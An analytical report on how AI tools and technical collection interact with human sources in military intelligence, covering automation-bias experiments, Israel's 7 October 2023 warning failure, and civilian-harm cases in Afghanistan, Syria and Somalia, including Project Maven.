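Few experiments have tested language models on intelligence work itself. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) asked 30 participants to brief a military leader on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Everyone had the same 50 news articles, about a third of which were irrelevant. A randomly assigned group could also use a tool that answered questions with references, summarised articles, and marked names and places.

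Under time pressure, the group with the tool wrote better assessments, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. Its members were no more confident in their sources than the control group. The sample was small, and one of the four researchers works for the AI company Aleph Alpha. Nitzl and colleagues caution that AI has limits when information is ambiguous or contradictory. The articles contained rival accounts of the attack, but all were published texts, so participants did not have to weigh a resident's report or decide whether to seek one.

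In larger experiments with civilians, the result depended on the quality of the advice. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-augmented predictions*, a study of 991 forecasters, that language-model assistants improved accuracy. But when the AI's answers were flawed, people did worse than they had without help, according to OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), a summary of research by a French and Italian team. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence more than doubled. The share willing to admit they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%.

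The fact that people admit less often that they don't know something matters most for human sources. Analysts send a question to a handler, or look for someone like the neighbour, because they realise they don't know something. A confident but wrong machine summary could keep them from realising it, and they could stop asking people without ever having decided that the machine was better.

### Missing what the machine did not flag

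Errors of omission are the closest match to this problem, but the aircraft experiments could not detect them. When participants received no advice, the round ended with their first answer, so researchers could not see whether the lack of advice had made them less careful. Researchers could test for such errors by giving one group of analysts a file in which the machine has highlighted several minor items but not an important one, and giving a control group the same file without highlights. If fewer people in the first group found the important item, the highlights would have drawn attention away from it.

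Outside the laboratory, omission errors are hard to recognise because nobody rejects or approves anything. Before the Minab school strike of February 2026, some personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date data, which would have given them a reason not to check the data themselves.

### Losing a skill through disuse

Most evidence on lost skills comes from outside the armed forces. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports an MIT Media Lab study which found that using AI can make people worse at detecting fake news, and compares this with how satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their way. Dobos and colleagues discuss a similar worry, "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave ethical decisions to software become less able to make them. Their experiment did not test this, since each cadet watched only 12 clips.

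Some skills are worth handing over to a computer. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies that manoeuvre more safely than they do. But a computer has no comparable advantage in judging whether a frightened informant is lying, and an analyst who seldom reads raw human reports gets little practice at it. To find out whether analysts are losing this skill, a service could test them without software before it introduces a new system and again a year later, and compare their results with those of colleagues who have not used it.

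### The targeter who clicked "accept"

The story of the once sceptical artillery targeter, which Manson told GZERO Media, is a single case relayed by a reporter. It shows that a trained soldier can come to accept one suggestion after another, but not how often this happens. It also does not show that he was wrong to accept them, since doing so repeatedly is reasonable if nearly all the suggestions are correct. He may also have been following procedure. Kahn and colleagues point out that the organisation is at fault if it has standing instructions for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

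His change of attitude is still plausible, and short experiments would probably miss it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, also argue that users question a system less as it keeps performing well, though they offer no data. The aircraft experiments gave each person only ten rounds of advice, which was right or wrong at random, so nobody saw a long run of correct advice.

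If 98% of a system's suggestions are correct, someone who carefully checks 50 of them will find one mistake on average, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. But at that rate, 1,000 suggestions would contain 20 mistakes, and 5,000 would contain 100. Even a reviewer who accepted only 8% of the wrong suggestions would let through one or two of the 20 mistakes and eight of the 100. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) accordingly treats how people respond to recommendations separately from how AI increases the scale and speed of attacks.

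A command could measure the targeter's problem in exercises by adding known errors to the list of suggestions and counting how many the staff accept. If they accepted false suggestions about as often as true ones, their approval would provide no check.

### When a machine and a person disagree

None of these experiments gave participants an AI assessment and a conflicting report from a resident or a recruited agent. The closest are three studies, all from before the current generation of AI, that used a simulation called Convoy Leader. Participants chose one of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map showing past bomb sites and insurgent areas favoured one route, and a human adviser recommended another.

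Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, varied the risk and found that their 40 participants relied less on the human when it was high. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust?*, found nearly the opposite with 126 students. Those who perceived more risk reported more trust in the human, and those who perceived a heavier workload reported less trust in the map.

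The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Lyons and Stokes set the level of risk themselves and recorded what people did, while Pearson and colleagues asked people how risky the task felt and how much they trusted each adviser. People can say they trust an adviser and still choose the other route. Pearson and colleagues also doubted whether the human adviser in the earlier experiment had given consistent recommendations.

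*Leading the Convoy* compared the students with 29 members of US special operations forces, whose average age was 38. The soldiers were significantly more likely to choose the route that neither adviser had recommended. This may mean that experienced people discount both machine and human advice, though the sample was small.

The human adviser in Pearson's version was an intelligence officer who spoke for 30 seconds on video. Participants might respond differently to an unnamed shopkeeper whose report comes through an interpreter and is graded F6. Wright (2016) came closer to local reporting. Participants received a commander's messages about whether there was activity in the area, along with a software agent's suggestions for the convoy's route. But the study examined how seeing the agent's reasoning affected complacency, not which source people believed.

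A second analyst cannot replace a local source. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared ways of combining human and AI judgements across ten datasets. People who had already formed their own view rejected wrong AI advice in 80% of disagreements. When a second person broke the tie between the first person and the AI, the wrong AI answer was overruled only 47% of the time, because people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. A second analyst looking at the same image of the compound may misread it just as the software did, whereas the neighbour knows things that aren't in the image.

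In a direct test, researchers would ask staff who vet targets to review files on sites whose true use is already known. Each file would contain an AI assessment and a conflicting report, with the assessment right in half of the files and the report right in the other half. The researchers would attribute the same report to a resident in some files and to a sensor in others, and state the same record of accuracy for both. They could then separate trust in the source from the quality of the information.

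Researchers could also measure how much weight people give a human report. Suppose the AI puts the probability that a site is military at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and a resident's report is five times as likely if the site is civilian as if it is military. The odds should fall to 1.8 to 1, or 64%. Participants who go down only to 80%, or 4 to 1, have treated the report as if it were 2.25 times as likely. If they gave the full factor of five to the same report from a sensor, they would be discounting the resident's report because it came from a person.

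Detecting a rise in wrong approvals from 10% to 20% would take about 200 independent decisions in each group, and more if each person made several. Some participants should first work for weeks with a highly accurate system, to see whether their trust grows as the targeter's did. Others should start without the human report but be able to request it if they accept a delay, which would show whether confidence in the machine stops people from asking for it.

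## What part did neglect of human sources play in the failure to warn of 7 October 2023?

On 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that had controlled the Gaza Strip since 2007, crossed into southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Israel's intelligence services are among the best equipped in the world, but they did not warn the forces on the border in time. Critics soon argued that Israel had come to rely on sensors and software instead of spies.

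Israel had few agents in Gaza and had also cut back its technical collection there. It nevertheless held enough information to raise the alarm. The shortage of human sources made the failure more likely, but it mattered less than senior officers' refusal to change their view of Hamas.

### Agents in Gaza

Two Israeli organisations could have run agents inside Hamas. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, is responsible for human intelligence in Gaza and the West Bank. Unit 504 runs agents for the army's Military Intelligence Directorate. Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, does not cover Gaza.

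Shin Bet published part of its investigation in March 2025. According to Israel Hayom, the agency admitted that it had struggled to recruit sources in Gaza, a task that was its responsibility alone. It cited limited access, the need to work from a distance, and a failed operation in the Gazan city of Khan Younis in 2018. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) summarises the result as a poor network of spies.

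The problem began earlier, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States. Shin Bet lost easy access to Gaza after Israel evacuated its settlers from there in 2005, and especially after Hamas took over in 2007. Israel also limited the number of Gazans who could work in Israel, which left Shin Bet with fewer people to approach.

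Unit 504 had no agents in Gaza before the war, according to All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* (2024) explains that the unit had shifted its attention to Lebanon. During the war, the unit reopened its section for running agents in Gaza after a break of more than a decade, according to Arutz Sheva's *ההצלחה המודיעינית במלחמה*, a Hebrew report on an army announcement.

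Jones and Geist Pinfold (2025) are less certain. In *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, they consider it unknown whether either organisation was running sources in Gaza. Shin Bet must have had at least one, because Hanauer and Connell describe a warning from an agent it considered credible. A 2024 Israeli media report claimed that Israel used thousands of informants in Gaza to find senior Hamas officials.

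That last claim may describe the war rather than the years before it. By 2024, Israeli troops were inside Gaza, and Unit 504 had led the arrest and questioning of thousands of fighters there and elsewhere. The number of informants is also weak evidence of their access. An informant who knows which flat a commander sleeps in may know nothing about a plan that only a few leaders have seen.

AI does not seem to have started the decline in human sources. Shin Bet lost its access to Gaza between 2005 and 2007, and Unit 504 must have stopped running agents there by about 2013, several years before the Pentagon founded Project Maven. But better technical collection may have made Israeli leaders more willing to do without agents.

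### Cuts to technical and open-source collection

Israel's technical coverage of Hamas shrank in important respects, which suggests that machines had not simply replaced spies. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence and cyber unit, cut its staff working on Gaza in 2021 and paused collection there overnight and at weekends, according to Hanauer and Connell. It also stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios, which it considered a waste of effort. The attackers carried such radios to coordinate their assault, which began at about 6.30 on a Saturday morning.

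The army had also given up much of its open-source work. A unit called Hatzav followed Arabic-language social media and, to a lesser extent, official media. The army downgraded the unit in 2016 and closed it in December 2021.

Israel made most of these cuts because its leaders were more worried about Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and violence in the West Bank. Within Gaza, they worried most about rockets. After Hamas fired 4,300 rockets in 11 days in May 2021, the army moved its intelligence effort from Hamas's fighters to its rockets. Only three people in the Gaza Division, the army formation on that border, were left to study what Hamas's ground units could do and what they intended.

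The information Israel did collect was mainly useful for bombing. Hanauer and Connell describe extensive knowledge of bases, tunnels and launch sites, which gave the air force targets but revealed little about when or how Hamas's leaders planned to fight.

Hamas also knew that Israel was listening. Its leaders gave orders in person, through couriers or over wired telephone lines. Jones and Geist Pinfold think Hamas members probably used monitored channels to say what Israeli listeners expected to hear.

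An agent close to the leadership could have helped Israel see through this deception. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who developed the attack plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza. He lost his post after disagreeing with the Hamas leaders Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. Israel could not have learned about that argument, or who won it, from a copy of the plan, but someone who worked for one of the three men might have known. But so few people knew about the plan that Israel could have recruited many more ordinary informants without reaching any of them.

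### The warnings Israel had

Israel had Hamas's plan, which the army code-named "Jericho Wall". The detailed version, 40 pages long, called for an attack on a Jewish holiday or sabbath. Drones would knock out cameras and communications before fighters overran villages and military bases. The attack on 7 October followed the plan almost exactly. Israel also had the following warnings.

| Warning | Where it came from | Response |
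|---|---|---|
| "Jericho Wall", obtained in 2018 and again in 2022 | Hamas documents | Officers treated the plan as an aspiration |
| Hamas's elite force was practising the capture of villages twice a week, July 2023 | Intercepts, interpreted by a Unit 8200 sergeant known as "V" | A senior officer called the scenario imaginary |
| Men with maps, drones and frequent drills near the fence, 2023 | Border observers watching camera feeds | Superiors dismissed the reports |
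| Hamas would attack around the end of September 2023 | A Shin Bet agent in Gaza | Managers did not pass the report up |
| Hamas would soon start a confrontation, late September 2023 | The army's "devil's advocate" unit | Senior officials kept their assessment |
| Dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards, 5–7 October 2023 | Technical monitoring | Shin Bet sent a team south, but the army did not reinforce the border |

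Only one of these warnings came from an agent. Egyptian officials say their intelligence chief also phoned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in late September to warn of a terrible operation. The chair of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee said Egypt had warned Israel, but Israel's national security adviser denied it. A tip from a foreign service also counts as human intelligence, though this one apparently gave no time or place.

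Most of the other warnings began with technical collection and depended on someone who understood what it showed. The border observers were young conscripts, nearly all women, who watched screens showing the Gaza side of the fence. They noticed that people who used to study the fence once or twice a week were now coming every day. The observers had gained some of the knowledge that a resident has of a street, though they were not human sources in the intelligence sense. One superior told them that the people at the fence were farmers. Another threatened an observer with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

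Sergeant V compared the intercepted drills with the captured plan and concluded that Hamas was preparing to carry it out. Ynetnews reports testimony that only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers, including V, insisted the plan was a real threat. Hanauer and Connell describe many more people raising the alarm. The two counts may measure different things, since someone could report worrying activity at the fence without having read the plan.

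### Why one report waited for another

The Shin Bet managers held back their agent's report because they expected more intelligence to arrive if Hamas came close to attacking. Caution about an uncorroborated report is normal, but a lack of further reports is reassuring only if the agency has sources able to detect preparations for an attack.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service puts the chance of an attack at 50% after an agent's report. If an attack is coming, the service has an 80% chance of picking up a second sign, and if none is coming it will pick up nothing. When no second sign appears, the chance of an attack falls to about 17%. But suppose the service has stopped monitoring radios and no longer collects intelligence at weekends, so it has only a 20% chance of picking up the second sign. The absence of that sign then lowers the chance of an attack only to about 44%. Staff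 who forget that coverage has been cut will be far more reassured by the missing sign than they should be.

In this case there were other signs, but in other parts of the system. V sent her warnings by email, and the observers reported to their own superiors. Netanyahu later told bereaved families that his son, who had served in combat intelligence, had said the observers' reports were "not going into a database". This account is second-hand, and Netanyahu had an interest in blaming the army, but it fits Hanauer and Connell's finding that Israeli intelligence had no formal system for sending such reports to everyone who needed them.

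Jones and Geist Pinfold point to Israel's lack of an equivalent to Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together material from every agency and agrees on a single assessment. Israel has only an occasional committee of agency heads and a National Security Council with little influence. No established body was therefore responsible for comparing the agent's report with V's analysis, the observers' accounts and the plan.

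Some of the signs were also more ambiguous at the time than they look now. By the early hours of 7 October, Hamas had activated about 45 SIM cards. It had activated 38 during the 2022 holidays and 37 during Ramadan in 2023, without attacking either time. An officer who knew only those figures could reasonably have expected another exercise, but one who also had the plan, the agent's report and V's emails would have had much stronger grounds for alarm.

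### The belief that Hamas wanted calm

The failure stemmed from an assumption, shared by most Israeli leaders, that Hamas was deterred, wanted to govern Gaza, and would not risk the money it gained from Qatari aid and from Gazans working in Israel. Israelis call this assumption the *conceptzia*, or concept, a word that comes from the inquiry into the surprise Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. Before that attack, Israeli intelligence was convinced that Egypt would not go to war without a stronger air force, and it explained away the evidence that Egypt would.

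The belief affected estimates of capability as well as intention. Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza border, assumed a worst case of several dozen fighters crossing at six to eight points. On 7 October, Hamas broke through in at least 60 places. The army's intelligence chief, Aharon Haliva, said publicly in 2022 that he expected the calm after the fighting of May 2021 to last five years.

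Hanauer and Connell fault politicians for moving intelligence resources away from Gaza, and political, military and intelligence leaders for then rejecting the warnings that analysts still managed to produce. Hanauer and Connell think Israel would probably have prevented the attack, or at least contained it much better, if officials had properly analysed, shared and acted on the intelligence they already had.

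Jones and Geist Pinfold trace the belief to politics. They argue that Netanyahu preferred to contain Hamas because its rule in Gaza kept the Palestinians divided and made a Palestinian state less likely. Netanyahu denies having had this strategy. His office also told the intelligence services what it wanted to know. If the government asks how to keep Hamas contained, analysts are less likely to ask whether containment has failed. Some officers censored their own reports.

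Shin Bet's findings fit this argument only in part. The agency criticised the policy of buying calm and said it had never considered Hamas deterred. If so, political pressure did not silence everyone. But Shin Bet also admitted that it never turned Jericho Wall into a scenario for Israel to prepare for, and called this one of the main reasons for the failure. Each institution has reason to defend itself. Shin Bet argues that warning of war was the army's job, while Netanyahu's office complains that the head of Shin Bet did not wake him that night.

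For the army's own review, a committee led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, examined 25 internal investigations and interviewed 80 officials. In November 2025, it similarly found that existing intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to Lappin (2025), in *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’*. But it also found failures in collection, faulting Military Intelligence for not tracking Hamas's growing strength or detecting its final preparations.

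A second retired general, Roni Numa, has been leading an inquiry into how the army handled Jericho Wall. His team's preliminary view is that Israel had the information but misinterpreted it, according to *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, a report by the Palestinian outlet Felesteen relaying the Israeli broadcaster Kan. The team found that reports of a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences went back to 2016 and 2017. Senior officers who discussed the 2022 version did not know about the earlier ones, so they thought the document was new and did not recognise a plan that Hamas had been developing for years.

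Witnesses disagree about who had seen the plan. Ynetnews reports that Netanyahu learned of it in 2018. Jones and Geist Pinfold, writing before that report, found no evidence that political leaders knew. Herzi Halevi, chief of staff at the time of the attack, says he heard of it only afterwards. A former commander of Unit 8200 said that his successor had not known of it, but Israeli television listed that successor among the officers who had seen it. Numa's panel can examine only the military, so it will not settle what politicians knew or should have asked.

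### Collecting, interpreting and listening

Israel failed at each of these tasks, and the failures reinforced one another. It collected too little about Hamas's intentions because it had few agents, was intercepting fewer communications and had closed its open-source unit. It misinterpreted the information it had because officers made each new sign fit their belief that Hamas wanted calm. When junior staff offered a better interpretation, their superiors did not listen.

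The weak agent network belongs mainly to the first failure. It may also have contributed to the second, because more reports from inside Hamas would have made the belief in its restraint harder to defend. Hanauer and Connell accept that analysts with more evidence might have made a more convincing case. But managers ignored the one agent who did give a warning, as well as people with far more detailed evidence, so they might also have set aside reports from additional agents.

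Rank and sex may help explain why officers did not listen. V and the observers were junior, and the observers' job had so little standing that more than 100 women had refused it despite the risk of prison. Several survivors believe officers ignored them because they were women. Jones and Geist Pinfold think bias may have contributed but warn against giving it too much weight, since officers also dismissed the attack plan itself.

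The army created the devil's advocate unit after the 1973 war to argue against the accepted view. By 2023 the unit had only a handful of staff, but its head warned officials in writing on 21 and 26 September and briefed the chief of Military Intelligence on 27 September. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger unit would have persuaded anyone.

Southern Command had also set up its own "red teams" to question the assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September, those teams largely agreed that Sinwar was being pragmatic and did not want to escalate. Setting up a red team does not ensure that it will reject the prevailing belief, or that anyone will act if it does.

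### How far was AI involved?

The most direct evidence about AI comes from Numa. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre*, he said in July 2026 that he had been shocked to find "very serious people" in army units who believed speech-to-text software could replace the soldiers who listen to intercepted calls. He objected that a machine would only supply the words, whereas an Arabic specialist understands the culture and can interpret what a speaker means.

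A transcript may also leave out a speaker's hesitation or sarcasm, or make a coded order look like small talk. An analyst who reads only the transcript cannot tell what was left out.

Numa's remark comes close to being evidence that automation displaced human knowledge, but it describes what people believed. He did not say how many listeners the units had removed, or identify a call about the attack that the software got wrong. The listeners interpreted intercepted calls and were not human sources themselves, so losing them would weaken understanding of the calls' context without changing the number of agents.

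Jones and Geist Pinfold argue more broadly that technical collection, including Unit 8200's AI, gave Israel the sense that it could see and hear everything and reduced its reliance on human intelligence. They cite two former senior officers who told the *Washington Post* that the emphasis on technology had eroded Unit 8200's "culture of warning". But they also describe Israel using technical collection to make up for a lack of human sources. These accounts are compatible, since Israel may first have turned to technology because it had lost access to Gaza, and then put less effort into regaining that access because the technology seemed to work.

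AI may also have changed what intelligence staff spent their time on. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, the army tried to get intelligence to its fighting units faster. Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff from 2019 to 2023, wanted to use AI to map targets under human oversight. Jones and Geist Pinfold argue that this served Israel well against Hezbollah but took attention away from the slower work of understanding what an enemy was planning. Analysts can keep adding targets for years without examining the belief that an enemy is deterred.

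Other critics blame reliance on technology in general. In *50 years and one day* (2026), Michael Milshtein, a former head of Military Intelligence's department for Palestinian affairs, lists confidence in technology over cultural understanding among the causes, alongside groupthink and contempt for the enemy. Doron Avital, a former special forces commander, told Lappin that the army had neglected old habits such as the dawn alert, when soldiers at outposts get up early in case of an attack. The border barrier is the clearest example of misplaced confidence. It cost $1.5 billion and carried sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, but the attackers quickly destroyed the sensors or cut their power.

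All of that equipment could fail without AI being involved, and the term "technology" is too broad to show what AI did. Senior officers and politicians believed that Hamas was deterred, but the published findings do not attribute that belief to an AI system's output. The episode also does not look much like automation bias, because officers rejected warnings based on technical data as well as the warning from an agent. One of the few alarms that reached the right people began with signs from a tool that Shin Bet had developed. At 3.03 a.m. the agency warned the army, the police and the National Security Council that Hamas might be preparing an attack.

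A program that searched old reports for documents similar to the 2022 plan might have found the 2018 version, and senior officers would have learned that Hamas had been working on the idea for years. Sources familiar with the inquiry told Ynetnews that Southern Command might then have asked for more troops. The program would have needed access to both documents, and officers would still have had to take the result seriously.

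AI therefore appears to have contributed to the failure, mainly through the belief that software could replace Arabic specialists and the attention given to targets. Numa's final findings could clarify this if they show how many listening posts the army cut because of speech-to-text software, and whether anyone checked the transcripts against the recordings.

### Reforms since the attack

The army's reforms deal with interpretation as much as collection. The Intelligence Directorate set a goal of training all its personnel in Islam and half of them in Arabic within a year, Israel National News reported. The training covers researchers as well as translators, and every brigade and division intelligence officer is supposed to know Arabic at a high level. Previously, officers outside the language specialisms received little such teaching.

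The directorate has also opened courses in Iraqi and Houthi dialects and recruited teachers from communities that speak them. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, are hard to understand partly because many of them chew qat, a stimulant leaf, as they speak. Speech-to-text software trained on clear standard Arabic would probably transcribe them poorly. The directorate also planned to reopen a department that promotes Middle Eastern studies in schools, which it had closed six years earlier to save money.

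The Japan Times (2025) described the aim as relying less on technology and building a body of spies and analysts who know dialects and radical Islamic thought. A senior officer was more modest, telling army radio that the courses could not turn soldiers into people who had grown up in an Arab village. It is unclear whether the directorate met its one-year targets. Attendance would be a weak measure of the training anyway, and it would be better to give trained and untrained officers the same recorded calls and compare how well they judged what the speakers meant.

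Human collection is growing too. In January 2025 the army announced that Unit 504 would recruit officers to double its number of agent handlers, and Arutz Sheva reported that the unit's commander had been promoted to brigadier general. The unit has also resumed work in Gaza, which ends Shin Bet's sole responsibility for agents there. Two services can check each other's reports, but they may compete for the same people or unknowingly count one informant as two.

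All Israel News reported in early 2025 that the army would revive Hatzav and improve the flow of reports from field units to headquarters. The devil's advocate unit was to grow from two officers and gain authority to question all of Military Intelligence, not just its research division. Its head would become a brigadier general. The higher rank may make the unit harder to ignore, although its September 2023 warnings had already reached the head of Military Intelligence.

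The army is still developing AI. In May 2026 it opened a unit called Alumot to build data and AI systems for troops in the field, according to Israel National News' *IDF launches new technological unit*. Alumot includes combat soldiers and information researchers as well as engineers. Its systems could help or hinder the wider reforms, depending partly on whether they include reports from Unit 504's agents and the border observers, and whether an Arabic speaker can correct the software's interpretation of an intercepted call.

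## What did strikes in Afghanistan, Syria, Somalia and Gaza show about technical data and local knowledge?

On 7 October 2023, Israeli officers missed a real threat. Forces can also mistakenly attack people who pose no threat, even when neighbours, relatives or employers could have explained who they were. The best-documented cases began before modern AI. In later cases, AI's role is sometimes known, sometimes disputed and often secret.

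### A telephone in Takhar, 2010

On 2 September 2010, US aircraft attacked a convoy of cars in Takhar province, in northern Afghanistan, and killed ten people. The NATO-led force announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province, and alleged that he also belonged to the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan. People in Takhar knew the dead man as Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. He was travelling as the agent of a candidate in that month's parliamentary election.

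*The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011), a study for the Kabul research group Afghanistan Analysts Network, drew on interviews with survivors, witnesses, police and senior Afghan officials. Clark also spoke to senior officers from the Special Forces unit that carried out the attack. The real Muhammad Amin turned out to be alive in Pakistan, where he gave an interview.

The mistake came from telephone data. According to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*, the Special Forces believed that Amin had acquired a mobile phone he had once called, and that he was using "Zabet Amanullah" as an alias. But a call between two phones shows only that their users were in contact, not that the caller later took over the other phone.

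The error was hard to correct because analysts believed that Amin used the name Zabet Amanullah as an alias. Hearing the phone's user give that name would otherwise have been a reason to doubt that the phone was Amin's, but instead it seemed to confirm that they had the right man. Intercepting more calls would have made them more confident without revealing the mistake.

A person who knew either man could have broken this circle by saying they were two people. Clark told The Independent that watching election coverage on national television or talking to locals would have been enough to find this out. Her study found that the military had acted in the "virtual absence of human intelligence".

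Local knowledge also failed to change the military's view after the attack. Senior Afghan officials could not believe that anyone had taken Amanullah for a combatant, and Clark considered the evidence overwhelming, but the military maintained that the two men were the same person. Officers who held on to their theory that firmly after the strike might also have rejected a resident's report before it.

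Data from one phone were little help in identifying the other passengers in the cars, whereas people on the campaign knew them. Clark asked US military lawyers whether being near someone on the target list could change a person's presumed status from civilian to combatant. The Afghanistan Analysts Network reported that a judge in London later refused to let a claim about targeted killings in Afghanistan proceed to judicial review.

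Published accounts of the attack describe phone monitoring and human analysts, not machine learning. The reliance on technical data went beyond one unit. In February 2014, the US news site The Intercept reported that the National Security Agency located people for drone strikes mainly through electronic surveillance rather than human intelligence. Forces could therefore put technical data ahead of human sources years before Project Maven began.

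### An aid worker's errands in Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, as the last US troops were leaving Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US charity. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, place the strike in a series of American attacks that officials described as mistaken or accidental, including the 2015 bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital that killed 42 people.

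Three days before the drone strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Commanders expected another attack and had a report that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Drone crews followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. They watched him stop at several buildings, pick up other men and load heavy containers, and concluded that he was carrying explosives.

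Reporters from *The New York Times* later interviewed his relatives and colleagues and obtained security-camera footage from his workplace. He had been driving colleagues to and from work, and the containers held water he was taking home. The Pentagon first defended the strike but admitted on 17 September that it had been a mistake.

The crews had seen the car, the passengers and the containers correctly but misinterpreted what they saw. Ahmadi's colleagues could have corrected the mistake because they had been with him that day. Public accounts do not indicate that anyone asked them before the strike.

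Lack of time only partly explains this, because eight hours is long enough to make a phone call. More importantly, the crews did not know whom to call. They had not identified the driver, the US embassy had closed, and the Taliban controlled the city. To find one of his colleagues, staff would first have had to recognise that one of the buildings where the car stopped was a charity's office.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike for the Air Force, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Because the crews expected a bomber, they took each ordinary errand as another sign of one. The strike prompted the Pentagon to reform how it protects civilians.

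Maven played no part in the strike, according to Kraus. One member of the Maven team blamed the deaths on Google's withdrawal from the project, arguing on LinkedIn that the ten civilians would have lived if AI had been used on military drone feeds sooner. This claim is speculative but has some basis. Said found that a child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss in real time. A computer-vision model might have detected the child and given the crew a reason to stop.

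The same model would not have corrected the original mistake. It could have marked a car, several men and some containers, but from above a container of water looks much like one of explosives. AI might have prevented these deaths by detecting children, but the crews would still have believed that Ahmadi was a bomber and could have struck him somewhere else.

### The vehicle at Barisha, 2019

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old father of five named Barakat was on his way home in a vehicle with two friends. All three were farm labourers who had just finished the day's work at an olive press. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing both friends and blowing off Barakat's right arm. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring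 group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) retells the account Barakat gave to the US broadcaster NPR.

Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. One of Maven's algorithms detected the vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. According to The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which covers the same investigation, the algorithm's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book on Maven.

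The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Public evidence about the men therefore comes mainly from a survivor and the journalists who followed up his story.

If Barakat's account is right, the attack was a mistake even though the software worked as intended. The model detected a real vehicle on the road but had no information about why it was there, so the commander had to judge whether the people inside were coming to defend al-Baghdadi. Without Maven, he might not have known about the vehicle and might have let it pass. But if it had carried armed men, the same detection could have saved American lives.

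Nobody could have questioned the neighbours during the raid, but staff could have learned beforehand how people used the road, for example whether the olive press was running and when its workers drove home. A careless question, however, could have warned al-Baghdadi.

The Americans did have human intelligence for this operation. Mazloum Abdi, commander of the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces, said at the time that his service had an informant close to al-Baghdadi who helped to confirm his location. The informant had access to the compound, but an agent who can identify the target may know nothing about the farm workers who pass by. A human source for a raid therefore doesn't necessarily provide local knowledge of its surroundings.

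A far deadlier failure had occurred in Syria that March, with human observers watching and no reported AI warning. *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes how US aircraft dropped three bombs on a crowd near the town of Baghuz. The attack probably killed about 70 people, including dozens of civilians. An analyst in Qatar who was watching the crowd on drone footage asked over a chat system, "Who dropped that?" Those who ordered the strike had not consulted the analyst.

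### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether AI changed the overall level of harm. Somalia allows a rough comparison of harm before and after Maven, which US special forces began using at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. By then, the United States had been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, for more than a decade.

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. It worked with The Intercept to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a detailed summary of the investigation. The third row is the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

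| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in that average.

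The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). With numbers this small, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The death totals are minimums and depend on how many reports reached Airwars from places where few journalists can travel.

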